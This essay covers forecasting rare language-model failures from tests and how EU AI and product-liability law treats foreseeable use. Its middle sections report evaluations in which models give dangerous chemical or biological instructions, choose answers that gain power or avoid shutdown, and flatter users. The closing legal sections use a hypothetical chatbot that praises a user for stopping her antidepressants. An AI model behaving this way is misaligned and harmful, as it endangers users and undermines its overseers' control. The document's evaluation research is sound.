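A thousand clean tests drawn from real use can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate a chatbot would fail three million times in a billion messages. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, can detect much rarer failures. But even a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages, the rarest OpenAI could measure this way, would occur 5,000 times in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to become prominent in use. A developer can learn about such failures before a release only by forecasting them from tests in which they never occurred.

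### Five thousand years between failures

Ordinary software has the same problem. In a 1984 study, Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its cause. He grouped the faults by how long one machine would have to run, on average, before the fault caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his figures and add a calculation of how much each group contributes to the failures a typical user sees:

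| Average time to a failure on one machine | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a particular 5,000-year fault. But if 10,000 machines ran the program all year, the fault would cause about two failures. Rare faults also add up on a single machine. A program with a thousand such faults would fail from one of them about once every five years.

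In each of the nine products, between 31% and 34% of the faults fell into the 5,000-year group. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), Derek Jones notes that Adams's data are among the few public fault records that include how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine use. He also calls the data set tiny. It can include only faults that somebody encountered, so any rarer ones are missing.

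Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should follow the frequencies of real use, as Musa recommended, because repairing the 1.4% of faults in the two most frequent groups would prevent 53.7% of failures. This is good advice if all failures do similar harm. If one of the 5,000-year faults could crash an aircraft, the rarity of its failures would not justify leaving it in place.

### Why longer testing is not enough

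Two papers from 1993 examined whether testing could show that software is reliable enough for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still need an average of 114 years to see one failure, and that failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

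Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating. The failure rate usually drops each time programmers repair a bug, and the drops may follow a pattern. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, which is about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second. The line reached that level at 23 bugs removed. However, programmers would still have to find those bugs, and the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

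Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude from a long run without any failure. If the program has run for t hours and the tester has no other evidence about it, they put the probability that it will run for another s hours at

t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. People can dispute how the formula represents a tester's initial ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable choice would close a gap of several factors of ten. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products or a mathematical proof about the design, adds some confidence, but they think it isn't enough.

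Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the lowest failure probability anyone can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. They deny that their earlier paper set the general limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 that some readers took from it. They add that faster computers have made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible. Whether the test setup and the oracle are trustworthy then matters more than the number of tests.

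That description fits chatbots well. A developer can generate millions of replies before a release, while nobody could run millions of test flights. But millions are still few compared with the billions of replies produced in ordinary use, and a grader has to judge each test reply.

### Elicitation probability

A language model's replies vary, so a query that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, to learn more from tests that every reply has passed. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both pass a single test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other has one of one in a billion.

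A tester can estimate this probability by generating many replies to the same query and counting the failures. The probability of one exact text is quicker to calculate, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in the text gives the chance that the model writes exactly that text, even if the chance is one in 100 million. This calculation leaves out other wordings of the same harmful content.

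Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model replies once to each. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The queries most likely to cause a failure usually contribute most of this risk. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a failure, and one query has a 1 in 5 chance. The 9,999 together would cause a failure about 0.1% of the time, while the one query would cause a failure 20% of the time. An average over a sample of ordinary queries would miss nearly all of the risk.

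A failure that is unlikely on any one query can become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found cases in which the overall risk was high although no single query was likely to cause a failure.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

The riskiest of 100,000 real queries will probably be worse than the riskiest of 1,000 test queries, and Jones and colleagues try to predict by how much. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

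score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all be very close to zero.

They then rank the test queries by score. In a set of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. Using only the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it:

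log(share) = a × score + b

To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

score = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Jones and colleagues base their use of a straight line on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In the one named after Emil Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues support this choice mainly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so experiments are needed to check whether the line fits a particular model and behaviour.

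Here is an example with invented scores. A tester measures 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line with a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. The first two rows below come from the test set, and the other two from extending the line:

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| One in 1,000 (highest in the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
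| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |

If the tester asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the chance of seeing any failure would be less than one in 8,000. If users sent 100,000 queries and the line held, the chance of at least one failure would be about 36%. The ten riskiest of those 100,000 queries would account for roughly three-quarters of the expected failures.

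### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in small samples of these queries and used them to forecast the highest probability in samples of up to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

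When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest:

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
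|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the riskiest query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The line was clearly better, especially at avoiding forecasts that were too low, which would give a developer false confidence. But some of its errors must have been very large. If 72% of the forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude and the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 on average, a factor of more than 2,000. The average error was still less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small. Such errors hardly matter for a model that answers a few thousand queries, but over a billion queries, a failure rate of one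 in a million means about a thousand failures, while one in a billion means about one.

Most of these forecasts concerned one exact reply per substance. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful instructions. The line correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its replies.

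The researchers also tried a case without attackers. A model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then checked whether any of these instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose an undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. The line's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the test set had led to the undesirable answer, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The line's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

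None of these experiments extended the line beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would extend it a million-fold, which Jones and colleagues could not check because measuring the true risk would have cost too much.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer replies

Generating enough replies to estimate an elicitation probability takes a lot of computation, which importance sampling can reduce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity while it writes. They generate replies with the unsafe version, then correct for how much more likely it was than the original model to write each one.

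Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some query once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so half the time. A tester who generates 500 replies with the original has only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. The unsafe version would produce about 250. If the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure:

250 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

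In practice, the correction varies between replies. The method can also give an estimate that is too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models and searching for the settings that give the most stable estimates. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The direct estimates used 10,000 replies per query, so the comparison provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000.

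Their direct sampling also shows how little we can learn from a single reply. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

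Some of those failures could be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. This grader seems to have been more accurate than that, since it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests when it graded another model, Olmo-3-7B. Still, a grader that is accurate enough for an ordinary test may be far too inaccurate to measure rare failures. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look 11 times as high.

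Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a query could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk when another user words the same request differently. Much as Jones and colleagues did, they used the estimates for many queries to forecast the risk of queries they had not tested. They also applied importance sampling to sycophancy and invented facts, which matter more in ordinary use than requests for harmful instructions.

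*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids creating an unsafe model by sampling only from the original. The method pauses the model at intervals while it is writing, estimates from its internal activity which unfinished replies are most likely to end in a failure, and devotes more of the remaining computing time to those. This also needs fewer replies than direct sampling. However, it still produces failures on purpose, which is harmless if a tester deletes the text afterwards but could be dangerous if the model is an agent that can act on real systems.

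Researchers also need a fair way to compare such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes new scoring rules for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An ordinary average of errors would barely distinguish an estimate of one in a million from one in a billion, since both are almost zero.

### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

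Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so each kind of query is equally common in both. They ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from the same 100,000 queries. Expected but unanticipated use breaks the assumption because the tests leave it out. If the tests contain no conversations in which a user corrects an earlier request, the ten highest scores come from other kinds of query, and the line fitted to them describes only how risky those kinds can get.

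A forecast can be wrong even if the tester samples fairly. Suppose that in the invented example, one real query in 50,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A random test set of 1,000 queries would have a 2% chance of including one. Among 100,000 real queries there would be about two, which would cause one failure on average. The line was drawn without such queries and predicted fewer than half a failure across all 100,000. The tester would need about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one of this kind.

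Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability in the larger set of messages was too low. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the larger set had only eight times as many messages as the test set and both came from the same random split.

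Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis explains part of this. With only ten scores, chance variation tends to make the line predict too much risk. The line tends to predict too little when a kind of query is missing or the tail of high scores bends upwards. Jones and colleagues' queries for each substance all came from one model following the same instructions, so they probably varied less than messages from thousands of people. The results on WildChat are therefore more relevant to ordinary use, although they concern only toxic messages and one simple behaviour.

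Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small part and a large part, forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow only changes that lower a query's risk, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, making the error itself about eight times smaller. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error of forecasts for one small model by a factor of 3.3, so the error itself fell by less than half.

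This can help with kinds of queries that are too rare to appear in a small test set but are present in the much larger training set. It can't be relied on for kinds absent from both, because training provides no information about how the model's risk on those queries relates to its risk on others.

Forecasts for ordinary software have the same weakness. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate that does not require knowing how rare its faults are. A fault that causes λ failures a year has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after t years of use, so its expected contribution to later failures is λ × e^(−λt). That is largest when λ = 1/t. Frequent faults will probably have shown themselves and been repaired by then, and rare ones contribute little. If the program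 started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t years is therefore at most

N ÷ (e × t)

where e is about 2.718. A program that started with 100 faults and has had 1,000 years of combined use on all its users' machines should fail at most once in 27 years on any one machine.

The limit holds only if people keep using the program in the same way and programmers repair each fault correctly as soon as it appears. When users move into a new area of the program, earlier use provides no evidence about the faults there, and t starts again from zero for that area. Bishop and Bloomfield saw signs of this in the records of a telephone switching system. Its failure rate sometimes rose temporarily even after long use, apparently because new sites had different configurations or patterns of calls.

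To limit this problem, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial before release, then monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. If users start asking for something new and those queries score far above the line, the developer may learn of the danger before the first serious failure. This method works only for behaviour that someone has already defined well enough to score.

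## European law on foreseeable use and misuse

A developer can forecast a failure only after someone has thought to define it. Two European Union laws affect which uses a developer has to think about. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies before and after they release an AI system. The new Product Liability Directive determines when people harmed by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer. Both laws use the word "foreseeable", but neither specifies how much foreseeable behaviour a developer must test.

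### Intended purpose and misuse

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system or releases it under its own name. Its instructions, advertising and technical documentation count as evidence of what it intends. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The Act has no term for misuse that is not reasonably foreseeable.

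Neither term matches expected but unanticipated use, because the Act classifies uses by what the provider intended, not by whether anyone worked out their effects. Most of the failures in the earlier cases happened during intended use, so an engineer who looked only for misuse would overlook them. AECL built editing keys into the Therac-25 so that operators could correct a prescription, and clearing the list of diners is a normal function of a bill-splitting app.

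### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, in four steps:

| Step | Uses covered |
|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Intended purpose |
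| Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Evaluate other risks, using data collected after release | Any use that appears in the data |
| Adopt measures against the risks from the first step | Intended purpose |

The last step, read literally, leaves out risks that come only from misuse. But a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they find in any step, as far as is technically feasible.

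The testing duty is narrower. Tests must help the provider choose safety measures and must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider must test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose. A provider might therefore assess a foreseeable misuse without testing for it.

Setting thresholds in advance is a good rule, because it keeps a company from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose a provider allows at most one serious failure in 10,000 conversations. By the zero-failure bound, it needs about 30,000 tests drawn from real use without a serious failure. Article 9 doesn't specify how to draw them, so the provider could try to use 30,000 rewordings of a few hundred questions. Article 10 makes this harder to defend, since it requires test data to be sufficiently representative for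 the intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a coverage requirement, and it doesn't extend to misuse.

The European Union's *Article 72* (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime. Providers use these data in the third step in the table. If people begin to use the system in a way that nobody had listed, the provider has to evaluate the new risks.

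### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In early December 2026 the timetable looks like this:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First bans on harmful AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
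| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

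In practice, the monitoring duty in Article 72 is delayed too, although the omnibus did not postpone it directly. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start to apply on the last two dates. Most systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating.

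### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Under its safety chapter, signatories should run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and gather information from real use after release, for example through user feedback. Open-ended testing is a sensible way to look for failures that nobody has listed, but the code sets no figure for how much it must cover.

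The chapter covers only systemic risks, which Article 3 defines as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. Flattery in personal advice fits this definition poorly. It could spread at scale, as the GPT-4o update showed, but Yang and colleagues found that small models are sycophantic too, so a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

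According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Uber, someone who owned the risk of hitting jaywalkers would have had a reason to ask both the driver trainers and the software engineers about it.

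The European Union notes in the omnibus that signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission has also begun to ask about particular failures. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### When software counts as defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive and explicitly covers software. The old rules still cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which matters for chatbots.

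A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, whether it keeps learning after release, and its reasonably foreseeable use. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article mentions only use. The change probably matters less than it seems, because under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

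A company can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. "Objective" means that the company can't rely on its own ignorance. If the company still controls the product, knowledge gained after release can also count. A developer that released a flattering chatbot today would have great difficulty using this defence, since sycophancy tests have existed since 2022.

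It is harder to judge whether the defence applies to very rare failures. Testers could probably find a failure that occurs once in a billion replies by running three billion tests, but few developers could afford to grade them all. The directive does not specify whether a defect counts as discoverable if finding it would be prohibitively expensive. Countries may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it.

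### A chatbot that gives medical advice against its terms

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as an assistant for everyday life, but its terms of use forbid medical and emotional advice. A user asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressants, and the chatbot praises her courage. She stops taking them and ends up in hospital.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar conflict between advertising and terms. A provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms can't rely on the exclusion if its examples or product positioning promote them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and concern high-risk uses, but the same reasoning should apply here, because the definition of intended purpose includes advertising:

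| How the company presents the chatbot | Likely status of the user's question |
|---|---|
| Advertises it for health or emotional support, whatever the terms say | Intended use |
| Advertises it for almost anything and excludes such advice only in the terms | Probably intended use |
| Clearly excludes such advice in all its materials | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |

People often ask Claude for personal guidance, so a company that releases a general chatbot should expect such requests. The question is therefore almost certainly either a foreseeable use or a foreseeable misuse.

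Even so, Article 9 might not apply, because personal advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A chatbot intended for medical purposes can be a medical device, and it becomes high-risk if it needs an outside assessment as one. A general chatbot could also become high-risk because someone could use it for something that is on the list, such as screening job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, such uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the company presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. The company would then have to manage the risks to health from all the chatbot's intended uses, apparently including a conversation about antidepressants.

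Under the liability directive, the terms of use can't remove the company's liability, though a court may reduce it if the user was partly at fault. The company could also argue that giving her bad information does not make the chatbot a defective product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its design and training determine how often it gives harmful advice, but courts have yet to decide whether that difference matters under the new directive.

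The most useful evidence would be how often the chatbot fails. An expert could cut the conversation off just before the harmful reply and have the same model answer a thousand times, much as OpenAI replays conversations before a release. If 300 replies encouraged the user to stop her medication, the company could hardly call the original reply rare. If only one did, the court would have to decide whether users are entitled to expect a safer chatbot, and the directive gives no failure rate for comparison.

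The user would need the company's help to obtain this evidence. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, while protecting its trade secrets. This material could include test results for health questions and long conversations, the origin of the test cases, and warnings from employees. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. In either case, the company can rebut the presumption by proving that the chatbot was not defective.

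A company that avoids testing for fear of creating evidence against itself gains little protection. The state-of-knowledge defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, regardless of what the company chose to look for.

### No coverage figure in the law

The rules on foreseeable use give developers a strong reason to test common behaviour, but they are less helpful for deciding which behaviour to test in a system with thousands of common uses. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems, and that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies. The version published by CEE Legal Matters gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft forbids it. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk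 system without realising it, and a lawyer quoted in the article warns that these rules could cause serious problems later.

The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this criticism, because a company that advertises its system for everything can't avoid its duties through a disclaimer in its terms of use. But the guidelines don't help the company choose what to test. Aviation guidance is more specific and sets a coverage measure for each level of danger. For cars, ISO 21448 at least gives developers a way to sort scenarios that include foreseeable misuse. The standards that should provide such detail for the AI Act are late.

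Regulators can reply that providers don't need a complete list of uses before release, because Article 9 requires them to keep adding risks they find through monitoring. Legal scholars also defend flexible requirements. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art, in proportion to the risk. That standard becomes stricter as testing improves. Once most developers replay past conversations or test for sycophancy, a company will find it harder to justify doing neither.

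Requiring a fixed coverage figure could also make testing worse. Code coverage and neuron coverage can both reach 100% after very few tests while failures remain. A company that needed a particular score to sell its product would have a reason to reach it with as little effort as possible. Lawmakers could instead require providers to explain where their test cases came from and which known uses they left untested. Outsiders would then have a better basis for judging tests that found no failures.

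The new ban on AI-generated sexual images targets a harmful outcome instead of relying on a list of uses. It prohibits releasing a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Testers can check this by trying to produce the images with ordinary requests and known tricks. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that encourage people to stop taking prescribed medication. Such rules work only for harms that lawmakers can describe in advance, so developers would still need open-ended testing and monitoring to find the others.
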